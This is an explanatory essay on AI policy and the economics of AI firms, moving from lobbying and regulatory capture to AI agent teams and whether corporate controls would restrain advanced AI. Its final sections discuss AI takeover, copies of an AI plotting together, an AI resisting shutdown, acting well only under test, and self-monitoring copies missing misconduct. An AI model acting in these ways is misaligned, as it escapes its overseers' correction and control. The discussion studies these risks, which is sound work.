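American export controls restricted which chips Chinese companies could buy, but for a time Chinese AI developers could use restricted chips without importing them, by renting computing power in data centres outside China. The Department of Commerce issued a rule to address this loophole in November 2026. Avoiding a rule by moving abroad is harder for a business that needs to be near its customers. A supermarket with British customers, for example, needs shops in Britain, and those shops must follow British food safety law.

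A company can sometimes avoid a rule more cheaply by changing an activity's legal category than by moving the activity elsewhere. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, covers only developers that use more than 10^26 calculations to train a model. The threshold spares small companies from rules meant for the most powerful systems. But a developer that stayed slightly below the threshold would also be exempt, even if its model were as capable as a covered developer's.

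In the United States, a **super PAC** can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with the candidates. The largest network of AI super PACs, Leading the Future, favours light federal regulation, and much of its funding came from an OpenAI executive and investors in the company. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that the news site The Intercept found the network had routed over $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this breaks disclosure rules.

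### Why some large firms ask for regulation

A rule that raises a company's costs can still help it if the rule hurts its competitors more. Suppose every AI developer has to pay $5 million a year for a safety audit. That is 0.025% of revenue for a company that brings in $20 billion a year, but 20% for a start-up that brings in $25 million. The large company might willingly pay for the audit if the rule would drive the start-up out of business.

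Large companies also have less selfish reasons to want regulation. A careful company may lose customers to a careless one unless both must follow the same rules, and its managers may believe that the technology is dangerous. Companies that operate nationwide often prefer one federal rule to fifty state ones. At a panel in December 2026, CCIA's head, Matt Schruers, argued that inconsistent state requirements are particularly expensive for smaller businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

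The start-up example fits recent AI safety laws less well than it fits many industries, because several of these laws and bills apply mainly to the largest developers. If OpenAI or Anthropic supports such a law, its main motive can't be to burden small competitors that the law exempts. It might still hope that a mild law will prevent a stricter one.

### If influence is so profitable, why is it so cheap?

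Governments make decisions worth enormous amounts to companies, yet companies spend comparatively little on election campaigns. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2002) credits this puzzle to the economist Gordon Tullock. If a few thousand dollars could buy a legislator's vote worth millions, companies should bid up the price until it was no longer a bargain.

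Ansolabehere and colleagues concluded that campaign contributions mostly don't buy policy. Only about one in four earlier studies supported the idea that contributions buy legislators' votes. A senator from a coal-mining state will probably vote for coal whether or not mining companies give her money, and the companies are more likely to give money to a senator who already agrees with them. After adjusting for differences between legislators and between their voters, the researchers found little relationship between contributions and legislators' votes.

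Their argument is strongest for contributions, which are a small part of what companies spend on politics. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) estimates that 6.3% of large US companies' charitable giving may be politically motivated. That is about 2.5 times what their political action committees give to candidates, and 35% of what they spend on federal lobbying. These figures imply that companies spend about seven times as much on federal lobbying as on contributions.

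Companies may also spend little on influencing rules because the money has little effect, rather than because influence is cheap. It makes sense for a company to spend $1 million fighting a rule that would cost it $100 million, even if it expects to lower the chance of the rule by only slightly more than one percentage point.

The American elections of 2026 gave both sides of this argument something to point to. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, two rival networks with money from the AI industry spent at least $117 million:

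| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stricter AI regulation | Light federal regulation |
| Backers include | Anthropic and its co-founder Dario Amodei | Investor Marc Andreessen |
| Spending | Over $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races undecided |

Leading the Future's success rate is less impressive than it looks, because many of its candidates were in safe seats. In New York, it spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law. Bores lost his primary even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him. In Florida, Leading the Future spent over $2 million on adverts for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship and came out in favour of state AI regulation.

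But a group that wants to stop a law doesn't need to win most races. A federal law has to pass both chambers of Congress and avoid the president's veto, and most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes. Democrats won 56 seats, but even if they all support an AI bill, an opponent can block it by keeping 41 senators against it.

### What counts as capture

Critics of these practices often speak of **regulatory capture**, in which an industry's influence leads regulation to serve the industry instead of the public. Some people use the term whenever a company gets its way. *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, an article on 41 regulations and guidance documents from the US Food and Drug Administration, gives one reason to be cautious about such claims. Interest groups in the same process disagreed about whether capture had happened, even when they were given a common definition, and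 those that had failed to get what they wanted were more likely to say that it had.

Carpenter and Moss (2014) define capture more strictly in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. Regulation is captured only if it consistently or repeatedly turns away from the public interest and towards the industry's interest, and if this happens "by the intent and action of the industry itself" (quoted in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*).

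People disagree about what the public interest is, so Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests looking for it in laws that the legislature has passed and the courts have upheld. An agency that keeps favouring an industry over the purpose of such a law may be captured, and capture can range from weak to strong. This test works less well when companies have influenced the law itself, because the law is then no longer an independent standard.

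Colorado's AI law probably fails the test. EPIC thinks the state moved away from the public interest, and xAI's lawsuit was certainly deliberate. But the state changed course only once, the federal government was also suing, and nobody has shown that the state would otherwise have kept the old law. The lawsuits may still have caused the change. Researchers rarely have enough evidence to settle such questions, and Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, call the weakness of the evidence an "open secret" in their field.

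### Who is shaping AI law?

In September 2026 California passed two laws on independent audits of AI systems. SB 813 lets the state approve organisations with expertise in assessing AI risks. AB 1405 creates a register of auditors and sets standards for their independence. OpenAI supported both, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed them, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

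Neither law requires AI companies to be audited. But if somebody sues a company over harm that its model caused, the fact that it was audited under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* notes that the exact meaning of this is unclear, but courts may count an audit in the company's favour. Illinois went further in July by requiring annual independent audits of major developers of the most advanced AI, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

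The federal government left more regulation to the companies. At the end of September, executives of leading AI companies met President Trump and endorsed an approach that favours self-regulation over government oversight, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*.

People who suspect capture can point out that OpenAI supported SB 813, a law that lets it choose whether to be audited and may give it some protection in court if it is. People who think the state needs the industry's expertise can reply that few officials know how to test an advanced model, and that California needs competent auditors before it can sensibly require audits. SB 813's author also says the law carries out a main recommendation of the governor's expert panel. OpenAI asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements on the day the governor signed the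 two laws.

OpenAI's support doesn't show which explanation is right, because a company might support a law that is sensible or one that is toothless. Its response to proposals for stricter laws will be better evidence. One opportunity to see that response came in November 2026, when another panel of experts in California recommended compulsory independent testing, limits on using AI to design AI, and a power for the state to shut down dangerous models in an emergency, though none of this is law yet. In Congress, the original FRONTIER Act bill would have stopped states from imposing new audit requirements on developers, but one of its two authors proposed changing it so that stricter state laws would still apply.

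California's panel also suggested that state officials, rather than AI companies, could choose who audits each company. A staff member at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a state hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). Duflo and colleagues' experiment in Gujarat suggests that assigning auditors can help, at least when someone also checks their work.

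California would still have its own revolving door between AI companies and their auditors, because many of the people who understand a company's models well enough to audit them have worked there. Under AB 1405, an engineer who was responsible for a system cannot take part in an audit of it for 12 months, but after that she can inspect her old team's work.

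## Which of a corporation's limits would advanced AI escape?

Large corporations are slow inside mainly because they consist of people, who are expensive to find, take years to train and lose information when they pass it on. Advanced AI would be software that a company could copy, speed up or give more memory, so some of a corporation's limits might not apply to it. Other limits come from the work itself and would slow AI too.

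### Three kinds of superintelligence

A superintelligence is an intellect far more capable than any person's. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three kinds in his book *Superintelligence*:

- **Speed superintelligence** thinks much as people do, but far faster.
- **Collective superintelligence** consists of many minds that together far outperform any group of people that exists today.
- **Quality superintelligence** has better thoughts, which ordinary people might never reach however many of them tried.

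AISafety.info, an introductory website about risks from AI, places corporations closest to the collective kind. A corporation can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once. But no number of employees could write an operating system in a minute, and ten thousand average physicists would probably not have come up with general relativity before Einstein. Future AI systems might combine all three kinds.

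The following table compares some of a corporation's limits with what advanced AI might do about them:

| Limit of a corporation | What advanced AI might do | What could still limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Each new employee costs weeks of wages | Run another copy of a trained system | Computing power |
| Everyone has to learn the job separately | Learn it once and share the result | Rare situations with little to learn from |
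| Each expert knows a narrow field | Combine many fields in one system | Questions nobody can answer yet |
| Messages lose detail between levels | Pass on complete records quickly | The time it takes to process them |
| A person needs time to think through each step | Think through each step faster | Experiments and human approval |

Sharing what an AI system has learnt may save even more than copying the system. Suppose a company spends €100 million training one to handle insurance claims. If it runs 100,000 copies, the training costs €1,000 per copy. Another copy would need no further training, whereas every new human claims handler has to learn the job.

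One AI system could also hold knowledge that a corporation has to divide among specialists. The patient with a rash, failing kidneys and a numb foot saw three doctors who each knew part of the answer. An AI that knew all three fields could consider the symptoms together, so no one would have to guess which details a colleague needed.

### What a corporation can't do to its staff

In Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky accepts that corporations are superhuman at work that many people can do in parallel, such as designing an airliner. At other work, he thinks they are roughly as good as their best people. A company the size of Microsoft that wanted to win at Go in 2010 could have picked its strongest player, but that player would still have lost to the world champion. Yudkowsky considers corporate strategy more like Go than like aircraft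 design, and adds that companies often seem less clever than their chief executives.

He lists several things a superintelligence could do that a corporation can't:

- It could improve the basic methods by which it thinks, whereas a corporation can't redesign its employees' brains.
- It could think faster, even when each step depends on the one before.
- It could become one bigger mind to solve a problem that nobody can divide, instead of adding people who have to explain things to each other.
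- It could run more copies of itself, which would cooperate perfectly.

Yudkowsky expects these abilities to reinforce each other. An AI two months ahead of its nearest rival might use its speed to turn this into an enormous lead, and might think of tactics no human has ever imagined.

The list describes a hypothetical system, so a particular AI may not have these abilities. The last ability is the least certain. Two copies of an AI start with the same aims and knowledge, but if one runs the warehouse and the other runs the shops, they will soon know different things. They may then disagree about how many coats to send to each shop, even if both only want the company to make money.

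### A company run by copies

*What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, is about a hypothetical company in which AI does all the work, including the chief executive's. Patel is only 25% sure that such companies will work roughly as the essay describes.

Patel's main example is Google under an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Pichai can't supervise 200,000 employees, so he relies on filtered reports and about 30,000 middle managers. The AI company could replace all these managers with copies of "AI Sundar", who would review every piece of code and every product plan. A larger central system, "mega-Sundar", would absorb what the copies learnt. Patel thinks Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computing power for this system alone, because each of its decisions could be worth billions.

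A company could also copy a whole team of AIs that works well together. Patel quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who asked why outstanding companies don't clone themselves and take over every market. Branwen answered that corporations consist of people, who can't be copied. If an AI company found a better way to run a division, it could use the same software to run a hundred more.

Copying an AI would more reliably increase the amount of work a company could do than improve its best idea. A company that simply copied its best engineer would also copy that engineer's blind spots. In the earlier model, the best idea from a thousand independent people had an expected score of 165. If a thousand copies of one AI had ideas with a correlation of 0.9, their best idea would score only about 120, even with a perfect judge. Ten independent people would reach 131. The correlation is only illustrative,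 and a company could do better by training the copies differently to make them less alike, or by starting with an AI whose typical idea is much better.

Patel also claims the automated company would have no principal-agent problem among its staff, since the copies would all share the chief executive's aims. This assumes the first AI has the right aims and its copies keep them. Even then, Patel expects the problem to get worse between the AI managers, who would know nearly everything about the company, and the shareholders, who would know almost nothing.

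Patel also doesn't expect one company to take over the whole economy. A company that plans everything internally can drift from what customers want. A million copies of an AI might all agree that people need a talking kettle, but the company would only learn whether they were right by trying to sell one. He therefore expects profits and losses to remain the outside test of a company's plans.

Patel uses Coase's theory to predict that companies will grow because AI will lower *c(n)*, the cost of organising work inside them. But AI could also lower *m*, the cost of using the market, if it can find suppliers, negotiate prices and check contracts. Companies should grow only if AI lowers *c(n)* by more than *m*, as Coase pointed out about the telephone.

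### When head office can know what the shop manager knows

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that central planners could never gather all the knowledge an economy needs, because it is scattered among people who know their own local circumstances. Much of it is **tacit knowledge**, skill or understanding that people cannot easily write down or pass on. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) examine what happens to this argument if AI can extract such knowledge from records of people's work.

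Their model compares two ways to organise a chain of cafés. If each manager owns her café, she has a strong reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes, because she would keep some of the benefit even if she fell out with head office. If head office owns the cafés, it can coordinate them better. Let *N* be the number of cafés and *K* the number that head office has time to keep track of. Central ownership is certain to be better if

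*λ > (N / K) × (1 + α × (N + 1) / (N − 1))*.

Here *λ* is how many times more valuable extra effort becomes when head office coordinates the cafés, and *α* is the share of the value of a manager's effort that she could get without head office.

Suppose there are 100 cafés and *α* is 0.2. If head office can keep track of 20 cafés, the condition holds only if coordination makes effort at least six times as valuable. If AI lets it keep track of all 100, the threshold falls to about 1.2 times. This assumes that head office can obtain the managers' local knowledge. If it can't, the managers should own the cafés.

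These results are proved from the model's assumptions, which real companies may not meet. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's evidence from real companies mostly involves older technology. In the 1980s, the bakery chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at head office to tell its shops when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart connected its stores to head office by satellite from 1987, and its central managers decided what each store would stock. Both cases show that better information can move decisions to the centre, but neither shows that AI can acquire all of a shop manager's tacit knowledge.

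The two economists also give reasons to leave some decisions to people or machines on the spot. AI that handles common cases well may still fail in rare ones. A rover on Mars has to steer itself because signals from Earth take minutes to arrive. The law may also require a human pilot or judge, however good the AI is.

### Who answers the AI's questions?

Ide and Talamàs (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, add AI to Garicano's model of hierarchies, in which workers pass the problems they can't solve to an expert. The effect depends on what the AI knows:

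- If it knows as much as an ordinary worker, it takes over routine work and the most knowledgeable workers become experts. Firms become smaller, less productive and less decentralised.
- If it knows as much as an expert, some human experts go back to routine work. Firms become larger, more productive and more decentralised, and a few very large ones may have a single human expert supervising AI workers.

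This can be consistent with Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's expectation that advanced AI will centralise decisions, because the two models measure different things. Ide and Talamàs call a firm decentralised when its workers solve most problems themselves, even if those workers are all copies of one AI that head office controls. They also prove their results mathematically, assuming that human time is scarcer than computing power whenever people and AI work together.

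**Example: the expert and her AI workers**

Suppose an expert needs half a day to answer a question, and each AI worker attempts one task a day. By Garicano's span formula, she can supervise 20 AI workers if they solve 90% of their tasks, and 200 if they solve 99%.

But AI workers may also be faster than people. If each of the 200 attempts ten tasks a day, they will send her 20 questions a day instead of two. She still has time for only two, so she can supervise only 20 of the workers, although they are as reliable as before. As in the insurance company's claims department, she would never see the mistakes that the workers made confidently.

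Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, models AI as something that makes people easier to coordinate. The cost of coordinating each worker is

*c = c₀ / (1 + γ × K)*,

where *c₀* is the cost without AI, *K* the amount of AI and *γ* how well it reduces the cost. The number of people a manager can coordinate is 1/*c*. With *c₀* at 0.3, a newspaper editor can coordinate about three reporters. If *γ* is 1 and *K* is 5, she can coordinate 20, and the newspaper needs fewer editors. This is close to restating the assumption that AI makes coordination cheaper. Farach's simulations add that the gains could be widely shared or go mostly to the best managers, depending on whose work the AI improves.

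Some evidence from real firms suggests that hierarchies become flatter with AI. Farach cites a study by Ewens and Giroud of more than 3,100 US public companies, which had fewer layers of management after they adopted AI. Babina and colleagues found a similar pattern in companies that invested in AI. The pattern fits Farach's theory, but a company trying to save money might buy AI and dismiss managers at the same time, without one causing the other.

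### What happens when AI agents work in teams

An **AI agent** is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by taking actions, such as running code or sending messages. Researchers can put several agents in a team and test whether they avoid the problems of human teams. Most of these agents use large language models, which read and write text in small pieces called tokens.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team. In some teams the agents worked separately, in some they debated with each other, in some they reported to a lead agent, and in some they did both. The researchers ran 260 combinations of model, task and team, and gave teams and single agents the same overall computing budget. Results for five of the six sets of tasks were:

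| Task | Success rate of one agent | Change with the best kind of team | Change with the worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

The changes are relative, so the best team raised the success rate in financial analysis from 35% to 63%. On the sixth set, technical tasks that agents carried out by typing commands into a computer, one kind of team gained 2% and another lost 19%. The average change across all tasks and teams was close to zero.

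Financial analysis suited teams because one agent could read a company's official filings while others studied news about regulation and the company's operations. A lead agent then combined the results. In Minecraft, each step depended on the last. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the blocks and finished. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the supplies, though the lookup took no time and every agent could already see the supplies. The team used much of its budget on messages, which left less for thinking.

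The teams that reported to a lead agent needed about 28 rounds of reasoning per task, compared with seven for a single agent. According to a formula that Kim and colleagues fitted to their results, going from two agents to four multiplies the rounds by about 2.75. AI agents that communicate in text therefore still have to do extra work to coordinate. The researchers note that agents might avoid some of this work if they could share their internal data directly, as Patel expects.

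A lead agent also limited the damage from mistakes. By one measure, errors caused 17 times as much extra work for agents working separately as for a single agent, and about four times as much when a lead agent checked their work. But teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents.

Kim and colleagues suggest that a team is unlikely to help once a single agent succeeds more than 45% of the time. This is only a rough guide. A single agent exceeded that threshold on office work, yet one kind of team still helped, and the statistical evidence for the threshold weakened when the researchers allowed for having only six sets of tasks. They also tested at most nine agents at once, and newer models have since overtaken the ones they used, which date from 2025 or earlier.

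### Is it teamwork or just more thinking?

A team of five agents may do better than one agent simply because it makes five attempts. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, checked nine earlier studies for this problem. In one of them, a single attempt gave the right answer 67% of the time, and five agents that debated with each other reached about 71.5%. But the most common answer from five separate attempts, with no discussion, was right 74.7% of the time. In the paper's comparisons, teams did about four percentage points worse on average than repeated attempts or single agents on a similar budget.

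Information theory gives a reason to expect little from such discussions. If every agent has the same evidence, nothing they tell each other can add information about the answer beyond what the evidence contains. A discussion could still help an agent notice something it had overlooked, but the agent might also notice it by spending the same effort thinking alone.

A discussion could add information if each agent had a different part of the evidence, like the three specialists with one patient. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with one openly available model, and the debating agents did worse than random guessing among the four possible answers. The team had all the necessary facts between them, but the agents still had to pass on the right ones and combine them correctly.

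*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) similarly found that, when allowed the same amount of thinking, single agents matched or beat teams on questions that require linking several facts. Tran and Kiela expect teams to become competitive when a single agent can't make good use of all the information it is given, or when a team can use more computing power.

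The best case for using teams of AI agents is on very long tasks. An agent that makes a mistake in one step out of a thousand has a 37% chance of completing a thousand steps without a mistake, and almost no chance of completing a million. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) describes a system that completed a million-step task without error. The researchers had divided the task into single steps, so no agent had to keep track of the rest. The experiment shows that an organisation of AI agents can be far more reliable than any of its members, though few jobs in a company divide so neatly.

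### Brooks's law for machines

AI agents can read a project's files without taking up a colleague's time, so adding them to a late project should do less harm than adding people. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026), teams of 1 to 32 agents built web applications. Token use per agent fell until teams reached about eight agents, then rose. Total token use was lowest with one agent and rose with every increase in team size. The team-size results cover only token use, not whether larger teams finished sooner or built something better.

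Better agents might not solve the problem either. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri and colleagues sorted the failures of teams of LLM agents into 14 types. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that about 42% of the failures came from how the task or the team was specified, 37% from agents working at cross purposes, and 21% from poor checking. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models alone would not prevent all of these failures, because even organisations of sophisticated individuals can fail if they are badly structured.

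Agents that work for different companies have further problems. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes failures that arise only when agents have private information or serve different principals. For example, a buyer's agent that reveals the highest price its company would pay may be cooperating well with the seller's agent while harming its own company.

### When AI writes faster than people can check

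One company has already run into the next bottleneck. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year. The officer measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before accepting.

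The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average developer submitted 44 pull requests in April 2026, up from 21 a month in early 2025. The typical pull request also got larger, so the increase didn't come from splitting work into smaller pieces. The researchers cautiously estimate that AI made developers about 1.5 times as productive by this measure, and that other changes at the company account for the rest of the increase. The exact effect is uncertain because developers chose when and how much to use AI.

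The company's total number of pull requests tripled, but the number of people reviewing them rose by only half. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to check. The company responded mostly by letting AI do more of the reviewing:

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |

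This didn't cause an obvious drop in quality. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes than before, and AI-written changes were not followed by an unusual number of repairs. But He and colleagues point out that these measures can miss hidden defects and code that will be hard to maintain.

Other evidence also suggests that people review less when AI does more. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* that most AI-written pull requests in their GitHub data received no review, and that AI agents did much of the reviewing that took place. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers AI projects at 224 organisations. People who operated fleets of agents had a colleague review less than 30% of their changes, down from about half in early 2024.

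People may take longer to review AI's work than other people's work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 code review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than for code written by people.

Companies can automate some of this checking, but a second AI may make the same mistakes as the first, especially if it is a copy. There is also no quick test for the decisions that Patel's mega-Sundar would make, such as whether to buy another company.

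### What faster thinking can't speed up

An AI company also needs computing power to run its AIs. Copies may be cheap to make, but the company has to choose between running more of them and letting each one think for longer. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, spending on the main AI coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months, and the cost per pull request rose more than tenfold. The spending per developer was still small compared with an engineer's salary, but a company that wanted a million AI engineers would have to monitor the total cost.

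The speed of physical processes would also limit advanced AI. An AI might design a new drug in an afternoon, but it could not shorten a year-long trial, just as hiring more doctors could not. A better AI might need fewer trials because it chose more promising drugs, but it could not work out by reasoning alone what nobody has yet measured.

Suppose a company needs 100 days to develop a new paint. Its staff spend 70 days on design and paperwork, the paint spends 20 days in a weathering test, and managers take 10 days to read the results and approve the product. The project would take just under 31 days if AI did the design and paperwork a hundred times faster, and 30 days if AI did them a million times faster.

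The company can't shorten the weathering test, so the most tempting delay to cut is the ten days managers take to approve the paint. Letting an AI approve it would save more time than any further improvement to the AI that designs it.

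## Does our record of controlling corporations show that advanced AI can be controlled?

A company that lets an AI approve its paint can sell it sooner but has one less chance to notice a mistake. Some people think societies can live with such risks because they have lived with corporations for centuries. Corporations have sold dangerous cars and polluted rivers, but none has taken over the world or wiped out humanity.

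### The case against AI, rewritten for corporations

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, uses this record to test the usual argument that advanced AI would cause a catastrophe. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, which usually means a risk of human extinction or of some equally permanent disaster. The argument has three steps, and Grace rewrites each of them for corporations:

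| Step | Advanced AI | Corporations |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | AI systems will probably pursue goals, because systems that do so are useful | Corporations pursue goals, because those that do so make money |
| Conflict | These goals will probably clash badly with what people want, because nobody knows how to give an AI exactly the right ones | A goal such as higher revenue can clash with what people want, and nobody knows how to give a corporation exactly the right goals |
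| Power | AI systems more capable than people could take control, either quickly or by gradually gathering resources | Corporations can do far more than any person, so they could take control in the same ways |

The conclusion of both versions is that the future will probably be terrible for people, but few people believe this about corporations. Grace grants that corporations cause real problems, but says people have mostly kept these under control, "for some definition of 'under control'".

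If the argument gives the wrong answer about corporations, one of its steps must be false for them. Grace suggests three possible reasons: corporations consist of people, who can restrain them to some extent; they aren't clever enough; or they don't pursue their goals consistently enough. Anyone who gives one of these reasons has to add it to the argument about AI and show that AI will be different. Saying that AI will be more capable than any person isn't enough, because corporations such as Boeing already are.

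Grace's comparison shows a gap in the argument, but not that AI is safe. A bridge that has carried cars for a century is probably safe for cars, but an engineer would want to know a train's weight before letting one cross. Grace considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, though she doesn't see how anyone could conclude that a catastrophe is overwhelmingly likely.

She also doubts that most goals would lead an AI to seize power. In her example, AI systems try to increase Amazon's market share while mostly obeying the law. People might buy far too much from Amazon, but murdering them would never be the best way to sell more. For a person or a company, taking over the world is so difficult and expensive that it would be a ridiculous way to pursue almost any goal. Taking over would presumably be easier for an advanced AI, but the argument depends on how much easier.

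### Are corporations too weak, or the wrong comparison?

One reply to Grace is that a corporation has no clear way to become more powerful than the rest of humanity. Even Walmart employs only about one in 4,000 people worldwide. Its staff don't all want the same things, and coordinating them is difficult. On this view, the argument fails for corporations at its third step, power. AI would not have the same limits, for reasons such as those on Yudkowsky's list. Developers will also keep building more capable systems, so a later AI might overpower humanity even if the first advanced one can't.

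This does what Grace asks, because it names a difference between corporations and AI. But the argument then depends on a prediction that AI will become stronger faster than people's defences do. A modern soldier could defeat a group of ancient ones, but he can't take over a modern city, because other people have modern weapons too. People defending themselves against a dangerous AI may likewise have other AIs to help them.

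The outcome would then depend partly on whether these other AIs sided with people or with the dangerous AI. Copies of one system have more in common than soldiers do, so they might find it easier to plot together. But many military coups fail because the plotters can't coordinate in secret or trust each other, and AIs might have the same problems.

AIs might also gain control without any plot. They could obey the law and leave people as the legal owners of everything, while people found it increasingly hard to get what they wanted. The record of corporations is less reassuring about this danger, since companies already use legal methods to weaken rules that would benefit most people.

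Another reply is that Grace should have looked at governments instead of corporations. The governments of the United States and China are more powerful than any corporation and have a worse record. Governments have built large stocks of nuclear weapons and come close to using them several times, and some have brought disaster on millions of people. Corporations may have behaved better only because governments would never let them have nuclear weapons.

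This reply accepts that the first two steps could be true of corporations, and explains that the third has failed so far because something stronger has always stopped them. That is little reassurance if an AI could become stronger than governments. But no government has ruled the whole world or wiped out humanity, so the record of governments doesn't clearly support the original argument. It mainly shows that powerful organisations can do much more harm than corporations have.

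### What restrains a corporation

Whether the corporate record applies to AI depends on why corporations have been controllable, and whether the same things would restrain an AI.

**Staff who refuse or report.** A corporation can carry out a plan only if its employees go along with it. Suppose a criminal plan needs 1,000 employees, and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody does is

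*0.99^1000*,

or about 1 in 23,000. If 1,000 copies of an AI carry out the plan instead, and they all make the same choice, the chance that nobody reports it is 99%.

Real employees do not act independently of one another, as Volkswagen showed by cheating on emissions tests for years. Copies of an AI might make different choices, because they would see different things. A developer could also train some AIs to monitor the others, but if the monitors are copies too, they may see nothing wrong with what the others plan to do.

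Becker's condition for deterrence assumes that the offender minds being punished. The legal scholar Kolt (2025) points out in *Governing AI Agents* that AI agents don't by default value money or freedom, so a fine or prison sentence may not deter them. Developers could try to make them value these things, but this might backfire. An AI that valued its own money would have a reason to cheat the customer whose savings it managed, and one that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist being switched off.

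Punishing AI agents would also fail to prevent many of the mistakes they make now because, as Kolt notes, harm often results from a lack of competence rather than bad motives. If an AI misunderstands an unusual question and tells a customer the wrong refund policy, threatening it won't help. The law can still punish the people who built or used the AI, but that will change what the AI does only if those people can control it.

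A corporation that tried to seize power would face other large companies, as well as governments with armies. AI systems could restrain each other in the same way if several developers had systems of similar strength. This would work less well if one developer gained a large lead, or if the systems gained more by cooperating with each other than with people.

Corporations and AIs both depend on other people. A corporation needs customers, suppliers, lenders and electricity. An AI doesn't need wages or food, but it needs computer chips and power. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) base much of their argument on the fact that an AI can't run without computing power, whatever its goals. People currently make the chips, own the data centres and can refuse to sell to an AI they don't trust.

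An AI could try to get around this by earning money, stealing it, or persuading people to help. Its dependence would also shrink as machines took over more of the work in power stations and chip factories. A company can replace its staff with machines too, but it still has to sell something people want to buy, whereas an AI might have goals that don't require customers.

Robert Miles points out that corporations are slow enough for governments to catch up with them. Suppose a regulator needs two years to write a safety rule. A manufacturer that redesigns its product once a year will have changed it only twice by then, so the rule may still make sense, but an AI company that updates its system every week will have changed it about a hundred times.

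The committees and layers of management that slow a company down therefore help its regulators. AI could remove many of these delays from companies without speeding up legislatures. Experiments and building factories would still take time, though, and Grace sees no strong reason to expect AI to improve extremely fast once it reaches human level. People have long used technology to make better technology, and the improvements have taken time. If AI at first did only a small part of the world's thinking, people might have decades to learn how to control it.

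### What people can do to an AI but not to a company

An AI lacks some of the restraints that apply to a corporation, but its developer can control it in ways that no regulator can control General Motors.

Developers can test copies of an AI in thousands of invented situations, but a regulator can't create a second General Motors, give it a faulty ignition switch, and see whether it reports the fault. Kolt describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately built deceptive AI systems to find out whether safety measures worked on them, which nobody could do with a company's employees.

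Tests are much better at finding common problems than rare ones. If an AI misbehaves in a fraction *f* of its tasks, the chance of seeing this at least once in *n* tests is

*1 − (1 − f)^n*.

Suppose an AI misbehaves once in a million tasks. Ten thousand tests have only a 1% chance of revealing the problem, but if customers give the AI a million tasks a day after release, it will misbehave about once a day. An AI might also behave well only when it detects a test, as Volkswagen's cars did. More tests of the same kind would not reveal that, however many copies of the AI the developer ran.

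A company can automatically record everything an AI agent does. Many agents also write out intermediate steps of reasoning, which the developer can read. A corporate board has no comparable record of what its managers do and think.

But Kolt warns that these written steps may not reflect how the AI reached its decision. An agent can also produce thousands of words for each action, far more than its user has time to read. At General Motors, a note that explained the ignition switch lay unnoticed in a file for years, and a developer with a billion files could easily have the same problem.

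Records also mainly help whoever holds them. People outside the leading AI companies know little about how these companies design and test their systems. A regulator that has to ask an AI developer for its records is no better off than one that has to ask a car manufacturer.

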